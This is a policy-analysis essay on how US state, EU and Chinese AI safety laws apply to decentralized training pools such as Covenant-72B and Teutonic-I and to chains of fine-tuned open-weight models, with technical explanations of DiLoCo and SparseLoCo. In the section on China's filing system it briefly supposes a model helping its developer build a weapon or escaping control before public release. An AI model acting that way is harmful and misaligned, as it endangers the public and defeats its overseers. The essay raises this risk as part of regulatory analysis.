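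As a partial remedy, California, Illinois and New York must each set up a way for members of the public to report incidents too, which works no matter how many people trained the model. But all three states require officials to review only the reports that developers send, and leave review of the public's reports optional.

### Security of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The state laws address this by requiring large frontier developers to describe in their safety plans how they protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to have adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

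This duty is the hardest to meet without centralized control. When a company uses data parallelism in its own data center, the same physical security protects every copy of the model. In a pool that trains this way, contributors may have complete copies in their own homes or offices, and any of them could take one. The physical infrastructure is then whatever the contributors own. The EU's wording has some flexibility, since a recital to the Act, which explains the drafters' intentions, calls for protection of the model and its infrastructure "if appropriate".

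How much secrecy matters for safety depends on whether the developer plans to publish the model's weights. If it plans to keep them private, a theft at any time defeats its safeguards. If it plans to publish them, a theft of the finished model a week before release changes little, unless testing would have led the developer to cancel the release. Securing the weights until testing is complete therefore clearly serves safety, even for an open-weight model. Published weights are no longer secret, and the American laws accordingly protect only unreleased ones.

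### Outside audits

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

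The audit checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on safety plans and disclosure, but doesn't directly establish whether the model is safe. The audit report must assess the company's internal controls, including how it appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible for them. The company may also require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises. These arrangements suit an organization with managers and an office, but the basic need is for an auditor to see reliable records and talk to people who can explain them.

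### Protection for whistleblowers

California and Illinois bar frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who warn the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these warnings. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings and update the employee every month on what they have done in response. New York's final text does not protect employees who give such warnings.

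Even within a company, the protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, although other whistleblower laws may protect their colleagues. It doesn't cover a volunteer who lends a project some GPUs and notices alarming test results, because a volunteer isn't an employee. Volunteers have no salary to lose, but an organizer could still expel them or threaten to sue under a confidentiality agreement. A law that protected anyone with inside knowledge would serve the same purpose and also cover volunteers and contractors.

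### China's filing system

A government can register AI models without measuring compute or identifying who trained them, as China does. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the authorities. The provider is the organization or individual offering the service, including to other businesses through an API.

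Under this system, the company that offers a model to the Chinese public must file whether the model was trained in one data center or across a thousand homes. The Measures are therefore much more neutral than the American laws about how developers train models. But they exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. That exemption makes sense for a government concerned mainly with what people read and see, but it would be a serious gap in a law meant to prevent catastrophes, because a model could help its developer build a weapon, or escape control, before the public used it.

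### Measures for named companies

The newest American commitments apply to named companies rather than a defined category. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter.) Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite the administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The two governments now want similar audits, Illinois through law and the administration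 through voluntary commitments.

The accord is clear about who has made the commitments and places no burden on anyone else, so by itself it can't discourage a pool or a small firm from training a model. But its standards might spread. Illinois must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet certain conditions, and a developer can then follow those instead of the state's own rules. If the new standards took one of these forms and met the conditions, rules that officials wrote with six companies in mind could become the usual way for other developers to comply.

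Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed stricter, compulsory rules for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess their models' risks and submit the models to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026).

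These proposals depend on centralized control even more than the existing laws do. Evaluators can work inside a company only if it has staff to question and systems to examine. To block a training run, the government must know about it in time and be able to reach someone who can stop it. With a pool, it might stop the organizer, but contributors who had saved the weights could carry on without one. The waiting period requires a developer to control how people use its newest model, which is feasible for a company that keeps the weights to itself, but nobody could enforce it on a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

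Amodei's plan and the White House accord both regulate companies more than individual models. This approach, called entity-based regulation, is easier to defend while a few large companies are far ahead of everyone else.

### What the duties take for granted

Some of the features that these duties presuppose are essential to preventing catastrophes:

- Someone knows roughly how large a training run will be, early enough for officials to respond.
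- Someone can stop the training, or delay the release, if tests reveal a serious danger.
- Nobody can take a complete copy of a potentially dangerous model before those tests are finished.
- The records are good enough for an outsider to check what the developers did.
- Officials can find a person or organization that is legally responsible, and people with inside knowledge can warn them safely.

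Other features reflect the way today's companies work, and different wording could achieve the same aim without them:

- The developer has shareholders, a business address and senior managers.
- The people who know about the risks are its employees.
- Its revenue shows how much risk it creates or how much compliance it can afford.
- It controls the buildings and the chips. What matters for safety is who can copy the weights or continue the training.
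- The same party plans the run, trains the model, holds the weights, tests the model and releases it. Several parties could share these jobs, as long as each job had someone who was clearly responsible for it.

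## Models trained across many sites and by many owners

In the spring of 2026, two projects reduced the need to train a large model in a single building. Google published a method for spreading one training run over several groups of chips that it owns. The startup Covenant AI released a 72-billion-parameter model that it had trained on chips belonging to dozens of participants, most of whom it knew only by identification numbers on a blockchain. The safety laws can be applied to Google's method with almost no difficulty. Covenant AI's model is too small for most of them to apply, but its developers published enough detail to work out how the laws would apply if it were larger.

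### Training with few exchanges

In ordinary data parallelism, the copies of a model exchange updates after every training step, which is practical inside a data center but far too slow over home internet connections. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that at a typical household upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would take about 5,000 years.

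DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, gets around this by making exchanges rare. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced it in 2023. A round of training goes like this:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of local steps, often between 30 and 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and sends out only the difference.
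4. The system averages the differences and uses the average to update the shared model. This is the outer update, and every site begins the next round from the result.

In symbols, let θ be the shared parameters at the start of the round, θₘ the parameters at site *m* after its local steps, and *M* the number of sites. Then

Δₘ = θ − θₘ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / *M*

θ_new = θ − α × Δ

where α sets the size of the outer update. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and a site in Ohio moves it to 0.90 while a site in Oregon moves it to 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, with an average of 0.08. If α is 1, both sites start the next round at 0.92, which is simply the average of their two values. DiLoCo's developers got much better models by adding momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one.

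With 500 local steps per round, the sites exchange data 500 times less often, and quality fell only slightly in the original experiments. But each difference is still as large as the model itself, so SparseLoCo, the variant that Covenant AI used, compresses it. Each participant divides its parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. It rounds each of those changes to 2 bits and uses another 12 bits to record its position. A block then takes 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 changes at the usual 32 bits each.

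Throwing away 98 percent of the changes would ruin the model if they were lost for good. Error feedback prevents this. Each participant keeps a running store, *e*, of whatever it has not yet sent, and adds it to the next round's difference before choosing what to send:

sent = compress(β × *e* + Δₘ)

*e*_new = β × *e* + Δₘ − sent

The factor β, which was 0.95 for Covenant AI, makes unsent changes from earlier rounds fade slowly. If a parameter should move by 0.02 and that is too small to send, the participant stores the 0.02. If the parameter should move by another 0.03 in the next round, the total is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.03, or 0.049, which may be large enough to send.

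Spreading a training run across sites still wastes some compute. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight hurt the model as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued to 10,000 sites, far beyond the evidence, a pool would need about six times as much compute as a data center to train an equally good model.

In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every site needs enough memory for the whole model. Other projects split the model so that each computer holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. The startup Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way over the internet, using more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. Splitting the model is harder to engineer because the computers depend on one another at every step. Its legal advantage is that no participant needs a complete copy of the weights, so several would have to work together to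 steal the model.

In decentralized reinforcement learning, contributors can spend most of their time generating attempts at problems, using a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 computers this way to train INTELLECT-2, but it trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized cluster.

### One company, several sites

In the original DiLoCo, every site waits for the slowest one at the end of each round, and one failure can hold up the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to wait. It divides a company's chips into independent groups, called learners, and a central program, the "syncer", manages the shared model. The syncer runs on ordinary processors and updates one of 24 fragments of the model at each step. It needs an update from only one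 learner to proceed, but it waits for others when there is spare time, and it gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. When a learner's chips fail, the other learners continue training, and the failed learner picks up the current model when it returns.

This matters because chip failures are frequent in very large clusters. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. The Google team simulated such clusters and compared eight learners with ordinary data parallelism in a single group that can shrink when chips fail and grow back afterward.

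| Simulated chips | Useful work, one group | Useful work, eight learners | Uptime, one group | Uptime, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% | 88% | 100% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% | 59% | 100% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% | 42% | 99% |

"Uptime" here means the share of time when at least some of the cluster is training. The team simulated the failures and had thousands of real chips rather than millions, but they trained real models while removing chips according to the simulated failures. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained with the failure pattern of 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 percent on tests of text ability, against 69.7 percent for the ordinary method. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, so the results provide little direct evidence about frontier models with hundreds of times as many.

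Google could use the method to combine distant data centers, mix old and new chips, and borrow spare capacity overnight. It would still own or rent the chips, run the syncer and hold the weights, so its duties under the safety laws would be the same as if it had used one building. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run on 10 gigawatts of power, with 4 trillion active parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens of data. That comes to about 4.8 × 10²⁸ operations, 480 times the American threshold. A company that split such a run would have more sites to guard, but the laws give it no reason to prefer a single site.

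### How Covenant AI trained its model

Covenant AI ran its training on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in cryptocurrency for contributing computing to AI projects. Bittensor consists of many "subnets", each with its own task, and Covenant AI operated the one for training large models. It let anyone with suitable hardware join or leave, whereas earlier runs over the internet, including INTELLECT-1, admitted only contributors the organizer had approved.

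In the run that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*, each participant trained its copy of the model for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates with the others. The chips were therefore busy about 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size. An average of 16.9 participants, and at most 20, contributed to each update. At least 70 took part over the whole run, which covered 1.1 trillion tokens.

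Strangers could have sent in junk or copied one another's work to collect the reward. A validator guards against this with software called Gauntlet, which applies a peer's update to the model and checks whether this reduces the model's errors on a small sample of data. Each peer has its own assigned data. If its update helps more on randomly chosen data than on its assigned data, the peer probably didn't do its own training, and it gets a negative score. The validator then picks the best-scoring updates for the round. The software also scales the updates so that no single peer can dominate the average.

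Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, while Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 65.6 after training on about twice as many tokens. This is good evidence that a large model can be trained successfully over the internet, but poor evidence that decentralized training is as efficient as centralized training. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing data. Covenant-72B scored only 62.5 before its last 14 billion tokens, which were of higher quality and included many examples of instructions. The improvement came from this newer recipe, which a data center could also have used. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "not fully controlled", and their model did worse than Llama-2-70B on several other tests, including HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning (80.6 against 84.3).

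Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but that it was a little old-fashioned for 2026, which seems right. A fairer test of the method would be to train the same model on the same data both ways, as the Google team did with its much smaller models.

The claim that anyone could join also needs qualification. Each peer needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are data center hardware, although BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the contributors as anonymous people on home internet connections. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the rental cost at about $50 an hour and argues that almost nobody could join in practice. Cruz works on a rival project, but the hardware requirement is not in dispute. So the run had many owners by the standards of frontier AI,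 but far fewer than the thousands of volunteers that the word "decentralized" suggests.

Covenant AI also kept a good deal of control. It chose the model's design and data. When fewer peers joined than it expected, it stretched the training schedule to reach its target number of tokens, and when progress stalled late in the run, it cut the size of the outer updates from 1 to 0.65. It then fine-tuned the finished model itself, outside the network. All the peers' updates passed through storage accounts at one company, Cloudflare. Covenant-72B counts as decentralized training only because the usual definition allows a little central control, and in some respects the run had more than that.

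### Who is the provider of Covenant-72B?

Training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard formula (6 × 72.7 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens), and the later fine-tuning added just over 1 percent. That total is nearly five times the European guideline for a general-purpose model, but only about one-twentieth of the European threshold for systemic risk and 1/200 of the American and South Korean thresholds, so only the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models can apply.

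Those duties are light for this model. Covenant AI released it under the Apache License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without charge, as the European Commission requires for the open-source exemptions. A license that forbade commercial use, or required a separate agreement once a product had many users, would not qualify. The developer must also publish the weights, the model's design and information on how to use it, and must not make money from access, for example by offering the model only on a website with advertisements. A provider that meets these conditions still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Somebody could write both for Covenant-72B in a few days, because nearly all of the data came from a known public collection of web text.

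It is less obvious who that somebody is, because the peers did nearly all the computing, the validator decided whose work counted, the blockchain handled coordination and rewards, and Covenant AI organized the run and released the result.

Covenant AI is by far the best candidate for provider. The Commission usually treats the coordinator of a consortium as the provider, including when a model is developed by "different individuals or organisations", though in some cases the consortium itself might be the provider. Covenant AI coordinated the run, and the model carries its name. A volunteer project might argue that it isn't a commercial activity, but that argument would be hard to make for a company on a network that pays its participants.

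The peers are like contractors, since each trained for a while on terms that Covenant AI had set and released nothing under its own name. A validator has more influence because it can reject a peer's work, but it applies a scoring method that someone else designed. The blockchain can't be a provider because it is software and records. The people who control Bittensor could be providers, but they didn't release the model.

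The European rules therefore pass this test quite well. They apply to the one organization that could carry out the duties, regardless of who owned the chips. There is also no sign that they affected how Covenant AI trained the model. Two short documents cost very little compared with three months of computing on more than a hundred B200s.

### Control in an open network

On 9 April 2026, a month after the model's release, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), three people jointly hold the keys needed to upgrade the network. Dare claimed that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by suspending its subnets' rewards, taking away its power to moderate its own discussion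 channels and selling tokens at damaging moments.

Steeves denied most of this the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had no power to suspend rewards. He said he had sold some of his subnet holdings, which reduced the subnets' rewards as anyone's sale would have, and had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting critical posts. He did not respond to the claim about the keys.

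Outsiders can't settle who was right. But even by Steeves's account, one large token holder could noticeably change what a subnet's contributors earned. Several parties had some control over the project. Covenant AI set the training recipe, three keyholders could change the underlying network, and large investors influenced contributors' pay. A regulator would therefore have someone to contact, despite the word "permissionless".

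The break also showed a limit on the organizer's power. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, reports that community members restarted Covenant AI's three subnets from their open-source code, without the company. Covenant AI is presumably still the provider of the model it released, even though it left the network. But if officials had ordered it to stop a training run in progress, the run might have continued even if the company complied.

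### Larger runs since then

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. But their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. They would pass the legal thresholds much sooner. If compute grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, the largest decentralized run would exceed 10²⁵ operations in spring 2027 and 10²⁶ around the end of that year.

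So far the trend does not seem to be holding. A run of more than 4 × 10²⁴ operations would be due by now, and none appears to have finished. Several teams have announced models with more parameters than Covenant-72B, but a larger model can be trained with far less computation. Cruz calls Orion-100B, which had 100 billion parameters split across 16 stages, the largest training run over the open internet. The team stopped it after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so it used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 700 times fewer than Covenant-72B. The team also rented all 48 GPUs itself, so this was distributed training by one organization, with plans to admit outsiders later. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again* reports that another developer, Chutes, was about 140 steps into training a model of 176 billion parameters "for fun". The outcome of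 that run is unclear.

The most ambitious plan was for a model with a trillion parameters. BlockEden.xyz reported that Covenant AI's old subnet, now named Teutonic, had committed to start training it in mid-to-late May 2026. If every parameter were active, training the model on as many tokens as Covenant-72B would take 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ and exceed every threshold now in force. The model does not seem to have appeared. In August the subnet finished a model with 8.6 billion parameters, Teutonic-I.

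Teutonic-I is small, but the way it was made poses a harder problem for the law than anything Covenant AI did. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's page on the download site Hugging Face, it came out of a 70-day contest. Contestants took the current best version, called the "king", trained it further however they liked, and submitted the result. If a submission predicted text measurably better than the king, it became the new king and the next starting point. The contest ran 2,163 of these comparisons and produced 203 kings, the best of which was the 191st. It scored 75.3 percent on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, though the developers have not documented any check for test questions in the training data.

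Nobody has published the model's training compute, and possibly nobody knows it. Under the Commission's basic count, the total would include the starting model's training and the work of every winning contestant in the line that led to king 191, but not the losers' work. Each contestant chose its own data and hardware and didn't have to keep records. The total would pass the European guideline of 10²³ once the model had processed about 1.9 trillion tokens. If it did, someone would have to provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and the organizers can't write an honest summary without asking the winners what they used.

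The growth of decentralized training depends mostly on how many chips people will contribute. Epoch AI looked at two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A 100-day training run at that speed would use about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold for systemic risk but below the American threshold. The computers that maintain Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and AI chips worth the same amount would allow a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Bitcoin's contributors expect to be paid, so a run of 10²⁶ operations probably needs a similar incentive. Epoch AI thinks such networks are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. But the thresholds are fixed, so a network could cross them while still far behind the frontier.

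### A run above 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a startup organizes a run like Covenant-72B, but with 700 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens. Training would require 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations. At the speed of Covenant AI's peers, that would take about 6,600 B200 chips a full year. Each peer must hold a model ten times larger, so suppose 82 owners contribute 80 chips each. At Cruz's rental price, the computing would cost about $360 million before any loss of efficiency. The startup has little revenue, pays the owners in tokens and plans to publish the weights.

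Under the three American states' laws, the startup most naturally counts as the frontier developer, because it initiated the training and intended to use more than 10²⁶ operations. The owners might argue that they only rented out chips. Officials in at least New York and Illinois might reply that the whole group was "acting in concert", since its members worked on one model toward a common target. The startup has too little revenue to be "large", so it would have to provide a transparency report and report any critical safety incidents, but it would not need a safety plan, registration or an outside audit.

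European rules would be much stricter. Training would use ten times the compute at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, so the startup would lose the open-source exemptions and have to notify the Commission early. Covenant AI's experience suggests that early notification is feasible, because low participation changed its schedule but not its target number of tokens. Testing is also manageable, because the startup receives every version of the shared model and could pause between rounds to examine one.

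The design conflicts with the law's security duty because all 82 owners would have complete copies of the model months before anyone had finished testing it, and any of them could leak one. Splitting the model among the owners, as Pluralis and the Orion team do, would remove much of this danger. So would a contract requiring each owner to protect the weights and stop on request, but the startup would then need to know who the owners are, which would rule out anonymous participation. Above the threshold, the European rules leave reasonable room for decentralized training with approved members and very little for training with strangers. This restriction has a real safety purpose when a model might be dangerous.

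Suppose instead that the startup runs a contest like Teutonic's, and that 200 successive winners bring the model to the same total. The average winner contributes about 5 × 10²³ operations. Contestants competing for a prize are hardly acting in concert. On a literal reading of California's cumulative count, the frontier developer might be whoever wins the round in which the total passes 10²⁶, along with every later winner. Each could owe a transparency report after contributing about half a percent of the model's compute. The European rule on modifications produces the opposite result, because after the first few rounds no winner adds close to a third of the compute already used.

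That leaves the organizer, who wrote the rules, paid the prizes and published the winner. European law can probably treat the organizer as a provider, since the term includes anyone who "has" a model developed and releases it under their own name. The American definition depends on who trained the model or initiated its training, and an organizer could argue that it only held a competition.

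## Fine-tuned versions of open-weight models

Most people who build on someone else's AI model download the finished weights and train them a little further on their own data, rather than joining a shared training run. They often publish the result, which a stranger may then train further. No organizer decides how these models are trained, and the first developer may not know that the later versions exist. Far more people work this way than in training pools like Covenant AI's, so a law that handled fine-tuning badly could harm decentralized development more than one that handled pools badly.

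### Many modifiers, few base models

Hugging Face hosts 2.96 million public models, up from 2.43 million, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes the download site's own report on January to August. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most popular starting point for derivatives. Constellation Research, citing the same report, gives 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models, with roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives in a statement to Fortune (2026). These totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative, because many are only compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware.

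*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Qwen was the base for 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1 percent two years earlier. Meta's Llama had fallen from a peak of 44 percent to 11 percent. These figures exclude common types of compressed copy and models with five downloads or fewer. The AI Wire reports that most American releases with more than 100 billion parameters build on Chinese models.

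Many people modify models that come from a handful of companies. If a safety law led two or three of those companies to stop publishing weights, it would affect thousands of developers who had no duties under it.

Most chains of descent are short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face using the parent model that each uploader had listed. It counted about 191,000 pairs of a model and its fine-tuned child, 41,000 chains of three generations and 11,000 of four. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct children had children of their own. Five of the 18 were fine-tuned versions and the rest were compressed copies.

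Information gets lost as developers build on each other's models. On average, a parent model's documentation is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 percent of derivatives have documentation that appears to be written by software. The original developers are also disclosing less. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 39 percent of downloads were of models with disclosed training data, down from 79 percent. Someone three steps down a chain may therefore have little idea how much compute went into the original model, even though European law requires them to compare their own compute with that figure.

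### The one-third rule

Fine-tuning can produce a new model under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't specify when the person who did the fine-tuning becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

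DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit for modifying it is a third of that, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough to train its 37 billion active parameters on about 5 trillion more tokens. A hospital group that fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of medical text would use 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the limit. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently exceed the limit and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

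The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. A fixed limit would let people retrain small models extensively while restricting modest changes to large ones.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model was trained with and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise.

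| Original model | Limit if its compute is known | Limit if its compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming no systemic risk | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| A model with systemic risk, 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

If a modifier didn't know the figure, the limit for V3 would be 33 times lower. This shouldn't happen with V3, because anyone can estimate its compute from published figures. But it could happen with a model whose developer published only the weights, and the modifier would then face the lower limit because the developer hadn't disclosed its compute. The rule does give companies that want others to build on their models a small reason to publish their compute.

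If the original model has no systemic risk, a modifier who crosses the limit has to document only the changes and the new data. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier, as its new provider, takes on the systemic-risk duties. None of the July 2026 changes to the Act listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects this rule.

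Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the rule applies only when someone other than the original provider trains the model further. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's online service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the company modified it. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor, which suggests it could treat the company as the modifier.

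### Three modifiers in a row

Suppose three unrelated firms train DeepSeek-V3, each starting from the previous firm's version and using 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20 percent of V3's original compute. Together they add 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 60 percent of the original and well over the limit of a third. A single firm that did all this training would be a provider, but apparently none of the three is.

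The guidelines have no rule for adding up the work of successive modifiers. They compare "the modification" with "the original model", and it is unclear whether the original for the third firm is V3 or the version it downloaded. The choice makes no difference here, because the firm's share is 20 percent measured against V3 and 14 percent measured against the downloaded version.

The cumulative total that determines whether a model has systemic risk does cover the whole chain, because it includes the compute used to produce any existing weights. After the three firms, that total is 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If eight more firms each added the same amount, it would pass the European threshold, reaching 1.06 × 10²⁵. The model would then be presumed to have systemic risk, but nobody would clearly have to notify the Commission, because no firm would have come near the one-third limit. DeepSeek would still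 be responsible for V3, but not for the eleven other firms' changes to it.

The Commission could try to close this gap case by case. The one-third limit is only an indicator, so officials could argue that the eleventh firm had significantly changed the model's capabilities with less compute. But the firm could not easily have predicted that, and the guidelines aren't binding on courts.

This gap works against the idea that safety rules entrench centralized training. A single company that did all eleven rounds on its own model would have to add them up and take on the systemic-risk duties, which the separate firms would probably avoid. The rule fits this kind of decentralized development badly, and as a result makes it cheaper relative to centralized training. This weakens safety, because a capable model could emerge without anyone having a duty to test it. The danger is mostly hypothetical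 for now, since few people fine-tune on anything like this scale. The nearest real example is the Teutonic contest, with its long line of winners.

### Whose compute California counts

California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning in a model's compute total, but its wording may be too narrow to solve the problem of chains. It refers to modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold.

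If three firms in turn fine-tune a base model trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, each adding 20 percent of that amount, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵, the third firm's model has a total of about 1.06 × 10²⁶, just above the threshold. It is a frontier model if the original run counts no matter who carried it out. But the third firm has used only about an eighth of the required compute itself. Read together, the two definitions suggest that neither it nor anyone else in the chain is a frontier developer. The same reading weakens the argument that a late winner of a training contest would become a frontier developer.

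The broader reading counts all the earlier compute toward each modifier's total, so a student who fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model on a laptop would be a frontier developer and have to publish a transparency report. That is hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated wish to spare smaller companies. The narrower reading is therefore more likely to be right, though the statute doesn't settle the point. Under that reading, California's law, much like the European guidelines, adds up a single company's training over time but not the training done by unrelated companies.

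California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with modifiers more directly, through a fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, close to a third of its main threshold. That much fine-tuning would have cost roughly $21–30 million at the prices Jack Clark estimated at the time. The threshold would have spared almost every modifier, including the three firms in this example.

### Why the open-source exemption ends at systemic risk

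The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties because they can help research and the economy, and because publishing a model's weights, design and instructions for use already makes it fairly transparent. Developers must still provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, since published weights reveal little about that data.

Neither reason supports an exemption from duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study its dangers, but it doesn't make the model less able to help someone build a weapon. It also removes some of the developer's ways to respond. A company that runs a model on its own servers can quickly block a customer or add a filter. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but for an open-weight model this would at best remove the official download page, and existing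 copies would remain in use.

The cutoff is therefore sound in principle, but the duties increase sharply above it. A developer that publishes a free model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has to write only those two short documents. At 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it loses the exemption and takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

The Commission allows a free and open-source license to ban uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate. The developer may also verify who is downloading the model. Anyone who modifies the model may release their version under different terms, even as a closed commercial product.

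Developers who modify open-weight models don't always follow the original license. Laufer and colleagues compared the licenses of about 320,000 parent and child models and found that 15 percent of the child models had a different license from their parent. The changes tended to be from restrictive licenses, such as those Google and Meta wrote for Gemma and Llama, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0. Some of these changes may breach the original terms. If so, a derivative could appear to qualify for the exemption under a license that its developer had no right to grant.

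### How much a small fine-tune can change

The one-third rule is reasonable if large changes in a model's abilities take a lot of compute, but the evidence suggests that they often don't. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research on "downstream developers", meaning anyone who modifies a model that someone else developed.

Davidson and colleagues (2023) expressed the benefit of each improvement technique as the extra training compute that would have raised a model's score by the same amount. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

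For DeepSeek-V3, a fivefold gain on some task would be equivalent to training with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold for systemic risk. If the fine-tuning took 1 percent of V3's compute, it would be well below the one-third limit. This is only an illustration, because the gains were measured on older models and particular tests. Some of the techniques, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages, can improve performance without adding to training compute.

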